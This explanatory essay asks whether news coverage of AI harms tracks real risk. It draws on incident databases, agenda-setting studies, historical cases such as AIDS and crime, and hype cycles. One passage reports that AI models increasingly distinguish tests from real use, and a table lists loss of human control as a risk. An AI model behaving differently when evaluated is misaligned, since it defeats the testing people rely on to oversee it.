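# Does news media attention track the real trajectory of AI risk?

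## What it would mean for news to track AI risk

News coverage of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from voice-cloning scams to warnings that advanced systems could escape human control, and its volume rises and falls. Press attention is the amount of coverage a subject receives in a given period, measured as a count of stories or as a share of all coverage. Salience is how prominent an issue is compared with other issues, in the news or in people's minds. If AI stories double in a month when election stories triple, AI receives more press attention by count but becomes less salient relative to the election. The public tends to regard issues prominent in the news as important, an effect known as agenda-setting. Forecasters and officials often treat a rise in coverage as evidence that the danger itself has grown.

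News reports of an AI harm can increase even as the rate of harm falls, as the case of chatbots and self-harm suggests. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 12 entries on this harm for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that contributors compile mostly from news stories, up from two for 2024. Yet they estimated that the rate of harmful responses per conversation about suicide or self-harm fell by roughly two-fifths, while the number of such conversations about tripled.

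### Who reads the news as a risk signal

Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate large-scale catastrophes, goes through millions of news items a week, sorts them with language models and attaches probabilities to events that might be precursors. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on a public forecasting site, asked how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare "will occur" between February and May 2026, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD had counted 59 for the same months in 2024 and 103 in 2025. Its count comes from news articles, so anyone who answered was predicting press coverage as much as events in healthcare.

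The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* exists to give policymakers and others insight into the harms of AI systems. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models then pick out incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur.

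Risk assessors have a better reason than convenience to use news coverage. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) argue that technical assessments examine the AI system but miss its effects on society, which journalists cover. Reporters are also independent of AI companies, and they helped expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and the problems with COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting reoffending. The same researchers warn that an outlet's country and politics affect which risks it covers.

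There are few alternatives to news reports as a source of data on AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues counted only three jurisdictions that had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026: the European Union, California and New York. The two American laws cover only extreme events and a handful of developers, and neither requires anyone to publish the reports. The 42 AI risk and safety professionals the team consulted consistently wanted to know which harms were increasing. Counts built from news reports offer a quick, free answer. In TIME, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) said that incidents had been rising steadily. Reported incidents have, but the counts don't show why.

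### Three things that "AI risk" can mean

A claim that AI risk is rising may refer to AI systems' capabilities, the harm they already cause, or expected future harm, which includes harm from catastrophes that have never happened. These three quantities often don't rise and fall together.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This increase in capability mattered even if no attack followed, and the change in expected future harm depended on how well the safeguards held. Harm can also grow while capability stays the same, because a product with a constant fault hurts more people as more people use it. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI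 systems every week. Computer Weekly also quotes the report on an "evaluation gap", which means that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

Expected future harm has a simple definition. List the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its severity, and add up the products:

expected future harm = Σ (probability of outcome × severity of outcome)

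To take an invented example, a 0.1 per cent chance of ten million deaths adds 10,000 deaths to the expected loss, even if nobody has died so far. Nobody can observe the expected loss, because we see only the outcome that happened, not the probabilities of the others. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about it. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The probability of ten years without one is about 90 per cent at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower, so such a decade favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1, although the expected loss differs tenfold. The real probability also changes as AI systems change, so the last decade's record is a poor basis for estimating the next decade's risk.

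The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from capability tests, laboratory experiments, near misses, modelling and expert judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which capabilities advance quickly while evidence on risks arrives slowly. They also report that testing before release has become harder because AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Any comparison of news coverage with expected future harm therefore depends on someone's estimate of that harm.

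### Level, direction, timing and ranking

"Tracking", like "risk", can mean several things. In the strictest sense, coverage tracks the level of a quantity by staying proportional to it, so that twice the harm brings twice as many stories. Coverage tracks direction if it rises and falls when the quantity does. Tracking timing means matching the quantity's turning points, though coverage that peaks three months after the harm is still usable as long as the delay isn't erratic. Tracking can also mean ranking risks correctly against one another, so that those with the most stories are also the largest.

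If coverage of one risk passes the level test, it also passes the direction and timing tests. It can still fail the ranking test, because the number of stories per death may be steady for both self-driving cars and bad medical advice from chatbots, but very different between the two. Applying the four tests to each of the three quantities gives twelve questions, and a yes to one settles few of the others.

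In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database involving deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings of real people. Monthly counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After they adjusted the counts for public attention and the availability of deepfake software, the series shifted upwards in March 2022. If the adjusted series is right, the raw counts showed the correct direction but rose about a year late. The date is uncertain because the adjusted series still relies on reported incidents and measures availability by how many users of a code-sharing site had bookmarked the tools.

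Whether the press ranks AI risks correctly depends heavily on the measure used for comparison. Allaham and colleagues sorted the negative effects of AI described in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, into the seven risk categories of a taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category overall, and appeared in 37.3 per cent of the American articles. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the same taxonomy, lists no more than three incidents of that kind in any year. The difference probably arises because a list of incidents is a poor measure of lost jobs and widening inequality, which can seldom be tied to a particular date, although the press may instead be overrating the problem.

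Whether coverage is measured as a count or a share can also decide the result. The OECD reports that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If harm rose over that period, only the count moved in the same direction. One theme's share can also fall just because another theme got more coverage that year. This matters for work such as the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which studies proportional coverage across 14 themes.

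### From harm to headlines

Four factors link harm in the world to stories in the press:

stories = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability × stories per reported event

Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with an AI product that could cause a given harm, in units such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the amount of harm per unit of exposure, measured here by counting harmful events. Reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event gets any news coverage. For stories about harmful events, the equation is true by definition, because each factor's denominator cancels against the factor before it. But a reader of the news sees only the result of multiplying the factors, not each factor separately.

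The table follows an imaginary chatbot through two years. All the numbers are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 40 million | × 4 |
| Harm rate (harmful events per million conversations) | 20 | 10 | × 0.5 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 400 | × 2 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reported events | 10 | 40 | × 4 |
| Stories per reported event | 8 | 10 | × 1.25 |
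| Stories | 80 | 400 | × 5 |

Suppose that use of a chatbot quadruples and the harm it causes doubles, so that each conversation is half as dangerous as before. A perfect medical register would show the doubling, but an incident database that enters each reported event once shows a fourfold rise, and newspaper readers see five times as many stories. Someone who corrected only for use, dividing the stories by four, would conclude that each conversation had become 25 per cent more dangerous, because the figure would still include the change in reporting.

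Reporting probability is the least visible factor. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and pass it on; then the database has to pick the report up and judge it within scope. If 70 per cent of cases survived each of these six stages (another invented figure), about 12 per cent would reach the database. Real losses are far less even. A shocking answer from an American chatbot goes viral and gets recorded, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never come to a journalist's attention. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, lists emotional dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that build up slowly and rarely produce an event to report.

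The number of stories per event varies too. In Abraham and colleagues' data, 75 self-driving incidents had 565 reports, an average of about 7.5 each, compared with 3.8 per deepfake incident. These counts include only the reports that the database collected, but they suggest how much a ranking by stories could differ from a ranking by events.

The factors also don't move independently. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an incident index for insurers, points to two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. People report more incidents when AI attracts more public attention, but a single incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The second bias can hide a worsening problem. If exposure doubled, the harm rate held steady and the reporting probability fell to a quarter of its earlier level, the number of stories would halve while harm doubled.

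Many stories have no harmful event behind them. The OECD's monitor lists Tesla's plan to bring robotaxis to Europe as a hazard, although according to the entry no incidents have occurred. Human extinction is the extreme case. It has not happened, so the equation predicts no stories about it, but the press publishes plenty. Those stories follow warnings, reports and political disputes, and their number depends on how many people issue warnings and how newsworthy those people are.

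### What makes an indicator independent of the press

Testing whether coverage tracks AI risk requires an independent indicator, which is a measure of AI capability, harm or expected harm that is not built from news stories. If newspapers had printed nothing about AI in a given year, the OECD's count for that year would drop to zero, but California's record of self-driving collisions would barely change. State law requires every company testing such cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly collisions in that record with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

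Few records are this good, and news coverage can affect most of the substitutes. Company disclosures depend on how much the company spends on detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that lawsuits reflect the legal market's response to AI as well as the underlying harm, and lawyers and their clients read the news. Experts who answer surveys about future catastrophe read it too. Even a mandatory record is independent only as a measurement, because public reaction to a crash can change how much the technology is used without distorting the crash reports. Uber, for example, suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018.

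News coverage and incident databases sometimes influence each other. Abraham and colleagues recount how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post describing deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, *The Guardian* ran an article on industrial-scale deepfake fraud whose headline ended with the words "study finds". In its next roundup, the AI Incident Database (2026) mentioned that article and acknowledged that its intake reflects the prominence of deepfake scams in reporting. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), is an article about the growth of deepfakes in general, so the monitor counted a story about the trend as another data point in it.

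Reference works then repeat these numbers. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reproduces a chart of reported AI incidents from the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly statistical survey of the field. Someone who has followed the headlines may take the same rise in the Index as confirmation from a second source, but most of those incidents are in the record because a journalist wrote about them.

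## How well news tracked earlier public problems

Heavy coverage of AI's dangers goes back only a few years, too short a record to judge how well the press tracks them. Newspapers have covered crime, pollution, disease and inflation for decades, and governments kept figures on all four, so a forecaster can start with those problems. Few researchers have compared the coverage with the figures. Most studies of press attention examine its effect on public opinion, and readers can easily mistake those findings for evidence about the problems themselves.

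### Coverage and public opinion

For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election. They chose these voters because they seemed most open to influence, and asked them what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they collected political coverage from the five newspapers, two magazines and two television networks that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. The issues with the most coverage were also the ones voters named most often, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent stories and 0.979 for minor ones.

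Those figures are less impressive than they look. They compare all the voters with all the media over a handful of issues, and the correlations for single outlets ranged from 0.96 for prominent stories in *The New York Times* to 0.30 for those in *Time* and *Newsweek*. McCombs and Shaw also warned that the correlations did not prove that the press had set the voters' priorities. Later work made that influence much more likely. McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, refers to more than 300 further studies, and the vast majority of the comparisons gave correlations of 0.5 or higher. Some of the studies were experiments. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) showed volunteers news bulletins they had edited to include extra stories on a chosen problem, and the viewers came to rate that problem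 as more important.

These findings don't depend on any measure of the problem itself. If crime had halved before the 1968 campaign and newspapers had kept covering it as before, the correlation between coverage and voters' concerns in Chapel Hill could still have been 0.967. A poll that finds alarm about a danger after weeks of heavy coverage therefore adds little to the information we already had from the coverage.

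### Coverage and actual conditions

*The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), by the communication researcher G. Ray Funkhouser, compared coverage in American news magazines with opinion polls and official statistics across the 1960s. Coverage matched the polls well, with a correlation of 0.78, but matched the statistics less closely. Coverage of the Vietnam War, campus protests and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did, so the decline in war stories did not mean that the war was winding down. Funkhouser's *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973) concluded that prominent issues had not necessarily deserved the attention when they received it.

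Ader (1995) compared news coverage of pollution, public concern and real conditions in the United States from 1970 to 1990. It found that coverage increased although pollution fell overall. Public concern followed the coverage and was unrelated to environmental conditions. Coverage of waste, however, rose and fell with the actual amount.

The pollution result is somewhat less damning than it sounds. Over those twenty years, scientists learned a lot about the harm pollution does, so the known danger could grow while emissions fell. Coverage may also have helped bring about the laws that reduced emissions. When warnings help reduce a problem, a graph can make it look as if the press got the trend backwards.

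That defence is harder to make for crime. *Agenda-Setting Research*, by Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, reports that the share of Texans who called crime the country's most important problem rose from 2 per cent to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while the crime rate was falling. Over two and a half years, public concern correlated at 0.70 with crime stories in Texas newspapers, and at 0.78 with stories that presented crime as a threat to the average person. In 1994 crime also topped national polls as the most important problem for the first time. Loo, in *Creating a Crime Wave*, traces this to an unprecedented wave of coverage at a time when crime was falling. The coverage came first by Loo's dates, which counts against the idea that editors were only responding to public worry.

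Violent crime in the United States peaked in 1991, and by 1994 the rate had fallen only about 6 per cent, according to the FBI. Editors missed the start of the decline, but crime was still close to its worst level on record. Coverage of illegal drugs was a clearer failure, because drugs became a leading national issue in the 1980s without any increase in drug-related deaths.

The record is most detailed for AIDS, because American health authorities reported new cases to the federal Centers for Disease Control every month. Between June 1981, when doctors first described the disease, and December 1988, three major newspapers and the three main television networks carried 6,694 stories about it. Only 59 appeared in the first 23 months. At one point the *Los Angeles Times* and *The New York Times* both went six months without a story on AIDS, although the epidemic was concentrated in their cities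 and San Francisco.

The six outlets averaged 14 AIDS stories a month until July 1985 and 143 a month afterwards. Case numbers don't explain a tenfold jump at that date. The jump came after the film star Rock Hudson announced that he had AIDS. A month after his announcement, a dispute began over whether Ryan White, a 13-year-old in Indiana with the disease, could attend school. More than 10,000 Americans had been diagnosed by then.

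News coverage followed the long-term rise in cases but was a poor guide to almost any shorter period. Monthly stories and monthly cases had a correlation of 0.73 over the whole period, but any two quantities that both rise for seven years will correlate, even if they are unrelated. Comparing month-to-month changes avoids this problem. Earlier changes in case numbers did help to predict changes in coverage, accounting for 28 per cent of the variation, but mostly in the wrong direction, as a rise in cases tended to precede a fall in coverage three months later.

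These comparisons each follow one problem over time. The press has a worse record of ranking different dangers against one another. *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (Combs and Slovic, 1979) compared the deaths reported in two American newspapers with mortality statistics. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as murder did, yet the newspapers ran about three times as many articles about murders as about deaths from disease, and the murder articles were more than twice as long. Diabetes and emphysema hardly appeared. The pattern was much the same in both newspapers, although they served different readers on opposite coasts.

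News coverage still differs widely from what people die of. *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (Ritchie and colleagues, 2025), published by Our World in Data, compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage by *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56 per cent of deaths from the causes studied but about 7 per cent of the coverage. News outlets don't claim to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill, and few readers would want them to, but readers who judge risks by the amount of coverage will be misled.

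### How attention comes loose from the problem

The economist Anthony Downs offered an early explanation in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which describes an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages:

1. A problem exists, and experts or interest groups are worried, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often at their worst here.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which becomes confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
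3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines, as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest get bored. Another problem is usually entering its second stage by now.
5. The issue settles at a low level of attention, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes set up during the excitement often survive, and continue to have some effect.

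This sequence does not depend on whether the problem gets better or worse. Downs thought it applied mainly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many other people, and have no lasting entertainment value. A war with heavy casualties or a deep recession would not fit, because many people would keep suffering from it and so would not lose interest. The cycle resembles the hype cycle claimed for new technologies, although Downs described worry about a problem rather than hopes for a product.

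AIDS coverage departed from the model. After July 1985 total coverage never fell back to its old level, because as attention to one aspect of the subject faded, another took over. Hudson's illness drew attention to famous patients and White's case to children with AIDS, and disputes over compulsory testing and privacy followed in 1987. AI is broad enough that its coverage could also stay high for years as attention moves between job losses, deepfakes and chatbots, and the total would be very weak evidence about any of them.

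Downs did not explain how a single event could have so large an effect. *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality* (Kepplinger and Habermeier, 1995) examined German coverage of accidents, earthquakes and AIDS before and after a spectacular case of each. Reports of similar events became more frequent afterwards, without a matching increase in the events. After a striking case, journalists know that the public is interested, have a category for later cases, and look for more of them. Pressure groups and officials also notice and supply material. An event that would previously have received little coverage may then be reported as the latest in a series.

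In the equation linking harm to stories, a key event raises the reporting probability. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 40 comparable accidents happen every month and newspapers normally report 5 per cent of them, or two. If a disaster raises the reporting probability to 25 per cent, readers will see ten a month and reasonably but wrongly conclude that such accidents have become five times as common. Rock Hudson and Ryan White had this effect on AIDS coverage. From July 1985 to the end of 1988, the six outlets carried 191 stories about the two of them, around 3 per cent of their AIDS coverage. The rest of the increase came from stories that journalists could have written earlier but mostly hadn't.

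AIDS had received far too little attention before 1985, and the increase prompted by a celebrity's illness brought coverage closer to what the epidemic deserved. But the timing of the increase carried almost no information about the disease, and the earlier lack of coverage was not evidence of safety.

News coverage can also generate more coverage. In *Media-Hype* (2005), the Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman studied reporting on "senseless violence" in the Netherlands, a label that spread through the press after a fatal street attack in 1997. Once a story dominates the news, outlets cover it more because their rivals are covering it. Reporters look for older incidents that fit the label and ask ministers and experts to respond. Those responses are reported too, so a growing share of the stories is about reactions to the coverage rather than new incidents. Coverage subsides when there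 is nothing new to add, again whether or not the amount of violence has changed.

Agreement between outlets is therefore weak evidence that a danger is serious. Correlations in monthly AIDS coverage between pairs of the six American outlets ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. McCombs and Shaw found similarly strong agreement among most of their nine sources, and attributed it to shared professional norms and the influence of the wire services, agencies that sell the same reports to many newsrooms. If ten newspapers all take a danger seriously in the same week, they may not have reached that judgement independently.

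A false claim can also trigger a surge in coverage. In May 1983 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* publicised an editorial that wrongly suggested routine household contact might spread AIDS. Over the next four months the six outlets ran 201 AIDS stories, more than three times as many as in the previous 23 months combined. About a quarter of the 201 stories dealt with how the disease spreads.

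News waves can also raise official figures. Vasterman pointed out that once a type of violence has a name and a public profile, victims report more incidents and police record more. Something similar may have happened with AIDS. In the first two years of the epidemic, coverage over the previous two months was a better predictor of the number of cases doctors reported than case numbers were of coverage. News stories don't cause infections within a month, but they can help doctors recognise an unfamiliar disease. The AIDS result is only suggestive, because it rests on 23 months of data and very few stories.

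### Economic news does better

The economy is the main counter-example. *Television News, Real-World Cues, and Changes in the Public Agenda* (Behr and Iyengar, 1985) compared CBS's evening news in the second half of the 1970s with conditions in energy, inflation and unemployment. Coverage responded at least partly to those conditions. It also affected public concern beyond what the conditions themselves explained, especially when a story led the bulletin.

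*It's (Change in) the (Future) Economy, Stupid* (Soroka, Stecula and Wlezien, 2015) analyzed 30,000 American news stories from three decades. It measured how positive or negative the coverage was, rather than how much of it there was, and found that this tone reflected where the economy was heading, not just the previous month's figures. Tone was a poorer guide to how well the economy was doing at the time. During the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, coverage turned positive while conditions were still terrible, because they had begun to improve.

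Economic coverage is also biased toward bad news. *Good News and Bad News* (Soroka, 2006) found that British newspapers reacted more strongly when the economy got worse than when it improved by the same amount. Someone who follows such coverage will hear about most downturns but may keep worrying for some time after they end.

### A base rate, and where AI falls

Researchers have compared news coverage with actual conditions over time for at least nine problems: the Vietnam War, campus protests, urban riots, pollution in general, waste, crime, drugs, AIDS and the economy. Coverage moved in the same direction as conditions over several years in about six of them, and in the wrong direction for pollution, crime and drugs. This is weak evidence that coverage tracks conditions, since nine coin tosses would produce six or more heads about a quarter of the time. The cases also aren't a random sample.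 Researchers are drawn to striking mismatches, which makes the press look worse than it is. But Vietnam and AIDS count as successes only because matching the direction of a trend over many years is such an easy test.

A forecaster who knew nothing else about a problem might reasonably assume about a 60 per cent chance that news coverage correctly shows whether it is getting better or worse over several years. The record supports little more than a guess about whether coverage gets the timing of turning points or month-to-month changes right. When comparing dangers, the safest assumption is that violent and unusual ones get too much coverage and slow, common ones too little.

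Some features of a problem should raise or lower that estimate, and the most important seems to be regular official data. The US government publishes unemployment and inflation figures every month on dates announced in advance, and their release is unusual in being a news event itself. The press therefore has to report the figures, good or bad, even when nothing dramatic has happened. Data alone are not enough, since crime, pollution and AIDS also had official statistics, but journalists could ignore them because a murder or a celebrity made a better story.

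Direct experience also matters, mostly because it lets readers check the coverage. Weaver and colleagues report that coverage influences public priorities most on issues that most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy and government scandals. Shoppers would notice if newspapers wrongly reported that inflation had vanished, but few readers can check a claim about crime in another city.

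Novelty and drama, however, make news coverage track harm less closely. A new danger gets attention because it is new and loses it as the novelty wears off, regardless of what happens to the harm. Events with a victim, a culprit and a date get more coverage because they are more dramatic.

AI risks differ a good deal on these features:

| AI risk | Regular official data | Direct experience | Novelty | Drama |
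|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving collisions | Good in a few places, such as California | Limited to some cities | Fading | High |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | Partial, from victims' complaints | Fairly common | Fading | Moderate |
| Job losses | Frequent, but AI's share is hard to isolate | Strong for those affected | Moderate | Low |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Very little | Common but private | High | Low, until someone dies |
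| AI-assisted biological attack | None | None | High | Very high |
| Loss of human control over AI | None | None | High | Very high |

Coverage of AI's effect on jobs is the most likely to follow real conditions, because it most resembles economic news. But the monthly unemployment figures don't record whether AI replaced the workers, so journalists have to make that link themselves. California has good data on self-driving car collisions, but there was good data on AIDS too, and one shocking crash could increase coverage as Rock Hudson's illness did for AIDS. Many people have experienced fraud themselves, which should limit how far coverage can depart from the real problem. Emotional dependence may be widespread, but it is poorly measured and, like AIDS before 1985, easy to overlook until a famous or very young victim appears.

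Biological attack and loss of control have all the features that went with poor tracking and none of those that went with good tracking. No agency publishes a monthly figure that would make newspapers report a fall in the danger. Weaver and colleagues' finding implies that coverage will affect readers' beliefs unusually strongly, because readers can't check it against their own lives. Because the harm has not happened, the key events will mostly be warnings, resignations and laboratory results, as they were in the two waves of extinction coverage in spring 2023 and September 2026. The 60 per cent starting estimate is probably too high for these risks, and something close to even odds is easier to defend. Judging by the same record, a drop in coverage is not a reason to worry less.

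## What past technology hype cycles show

Newspapers cover AI as an exciting technology as well as a public problem, so coverage can fall because the excitement has worn off. The best-known account of this excitement is the hype cycle, a claimed pattern in which expectations of a technology surge, collapse and then recover as it matures. If the hype cycle were reliable, a forecaster could treat a slump in AI coverage as temporary. If a slump usually meant that a technology had stalled, a slump in AI coverage would be a reason to expect less danger from more capable AI.

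### The curve and its vertical axis

Gartner, an American firm that advises businesses on technology, introduced the hype cycle in 1995 to help clients decide when to adopt something new. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out what happens at each stage:

| Stage | The technology | The press |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | Laboratory prototypes, but usually no usable product | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention |
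| Peak of inflated expectations | Expensive first products that hardly anyone has adopted | Many articles on what the technology could do, then the first bad publicity |
| Trough of disillusionment | Some suppliers fail or merge, while others improve their products | Interest fades, apart from a few cautionary tales |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products; adoption starts below 5 per cent of potential users | Sometimes a second, smaller burst of excitement |
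| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, at around 30 per cent | Coverage eventually shrinks to a few specialist magazines |

Linden and Fenn's chart labels the vertical axis "visibility", but other accounts of the curve say it shows expectations. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, criticise this ambiguity. Neither visibility nor expectations measure how well a technology works, and the two can move in opposite directions, since a spectacular failure makes a technology more visible and lowers what people expect of it.

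Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where each technology sits on the Hype Cycle curve. According to Linden and Fenn, they rely mainly on the level of hype in the early stages and give more weight to maturity later, so early and late positions measure somewhat different things. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries among the inputs, so a technology's position is not independent of news coverage. Fortune (2024) reported that Gartner had moved generative AI past its peak and towards the trough. Because that move partly reflected news coverage, it can't independently confirm that coverage had cooled.

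The adoption figures matter more for risk than the shape of the curve. Media attention peaks when almost nobody uses a technology and has largely faded by the time millions do. A hypothetical product with 100 million potential users would have fewer than 5 million as it left the trough and about 30 million at the start of the plateau. If the harm rate stayed the same, harm would grow at least sixfold during a period when the press had mostly stopped covering the product, though better products might lower that rate. The gap between attention and use may also be smaller for AI, because chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people while press enthusiasm was still high.

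### Few technologies complete the cycle

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined 46 technologies in Gartner's energy and utilities reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it), they compared the hype cycle with counts of news articles and internet searches. As a result, they strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base the curve on a mathematical model so that its analysts could work with numbers. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. The two papers are effectively one test in one industry, because they share an author, the 46 technologies and the three test cases.

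*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) roughly estimates that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement, disappointment and then widespread adoption. Many others become common without going through this cycle. Of the technologies that do reach the disappointment stage, about six in ten never recover.

Gartner's model accommodates most of these exceptions. Linden and Fenn describe "fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, that skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, which in their account include AI, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghosts" work but lack customers, and "extinct" technologies lose to a competitor before they mature. A full cycle may take two years or two decades. Because the model allows so many paths and sets no fixed timetable, hardly any history could count against it, and a forecaster learns little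 from knowing that a technology is on the curve.

Failed technologies also tend to drop out of view. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies and found that more than 50 technologies appeared for a single year and never again. Gerard, a critic of the hype cycle model, points out that smartphones appeared on the "slope of enlightenment" in 2006 without ever having been at the peak, and quotes Mullany's conclusion that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle. People believe in the pattern partly because they remember the technologies that succeeded. If they look only at the difficult years of today's successes, they will find a recovery every time, because they have left out the technologies that never recovered.

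Waves of excitement about new technologies do occur. Shi and Herniman describe an analysis of several thousand statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle in all three fuels it covered. But technologies don't reliably recover after the excitement fades. The figure of six in ten also doesn't show that lost attention predicts failure. Technologies that never attract much excitement fail too, and without knowing how often, we can't say whether losing attention is a worse sign than never getting it.

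### Fuel cells and electric cars

A fuel cell turns hydrogen or another fuel into electricity without burning it. Expectations rose quickly in the late 1990s after Daimler said it would sell hydrogen cars by 2004, and Toyota, Honda and General Motors made similar promises. Excitement peaked in the early 2000s, and the carmakers then missed their dates. *On the relation between communication and innovation activities* (2015), which compares fuel cell cars with hybrids, suggests that the promises were so large because hydrogen cars are useless without filling stations. Their developers needed other companies and governments to invest as well, which gave them a strong incentive to raise expectations. Hybrids run on ordinary petrol, so their developers didn't need to attract this kind of investment.

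Hype about stationary fuel cells, which supply power to buildings, peaked in 2001 and gave way to disappointment, but development work continued largely unaffected. People had lowered their hopes for particular products but still believed in the broader case for the technology, and by then institutions supported it. Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012) found in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment* that organisations differed in how sensitive they were to such swings. Across the field, disappointment did the most damage where high hopes had not yet led to long-term commitments.

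Stationary fuel cells later did far better than hydrogen cars. Bloom Energy, an American manufacturer of stationary fuel cells, had revenue of about $1.5 billion in 2024. By the end of that year, American drivers had bought or leased fewer than 20,000 hydrogen cars in total. A forecaster could not have used the collapse of enthusiasm for fuel cells in the early 2000s to predict which of the two would survive.

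Electric cars show how far adoption can lag behind media attention. Melton, Axsen and Sperling (2016), in *Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation*, tracked coverage of alternatives to petrol in *The New York Times* from 1980 to 2013, alongside government research funding and carmakers' prototypes. Attention went to methanol, natural gas and plug-in electric cars around 1990, shifted to hybrids, hydrogen and biofuels over the following decade or so, and then returned to plug-in cars. Fossil fuels still supplied about 95 per cent of the energy used in transport worldwide when the paper was published, so none of these waves of attention had signalled a transition.

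But in 2024 carmakers sold about 17 million electric cars, more than a fifth of all new cars, according to the International Energy Agency. Someone who dismissed electric cars in the late 1990s because newspapers had lost interest would have been right for about ten years and then badly wrong. Sales grew because batteries improved, and a count of newspaper stories could not have predicted that improvement.

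### Hype about promise and alarm about danger

These cases are about hopes for a technology, but forecasters of AI risk mostly care about dangers. Hype usually starts with people who gain from high expectations, such as companies, investors and researchers seeking funds. Alarm more often starts with accidents, laboratory findings, campaigners and regulators, so the two may peak at different times.

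Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, seemed to cause its first public health scare in March 2006, when around 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a household spray called Magic Nano. The country's risk assessment agency then established that the spray contained no nanoparticles. More worrying evidence came two years later, when a team led by the toxicologist Craig Poland injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long nanotubes caused the kind of damage that asbestos does. This didn't settle the risk to workers, who would breathe nanotubes in rather than have them injected. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic and judged the evidence too thin to classify the others.

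Toxicologists therefore still had too few answers years after the scare over the spray had passed. This makes long-run counts of stories about nanotechnology's risks, such as the one Friedman and Egolf published in 2011, hard to interpret. Stories about a false alarm and stories about a mouse experiment both add to the total, and a quiet year may only mean that researchers haven't finished their studies.

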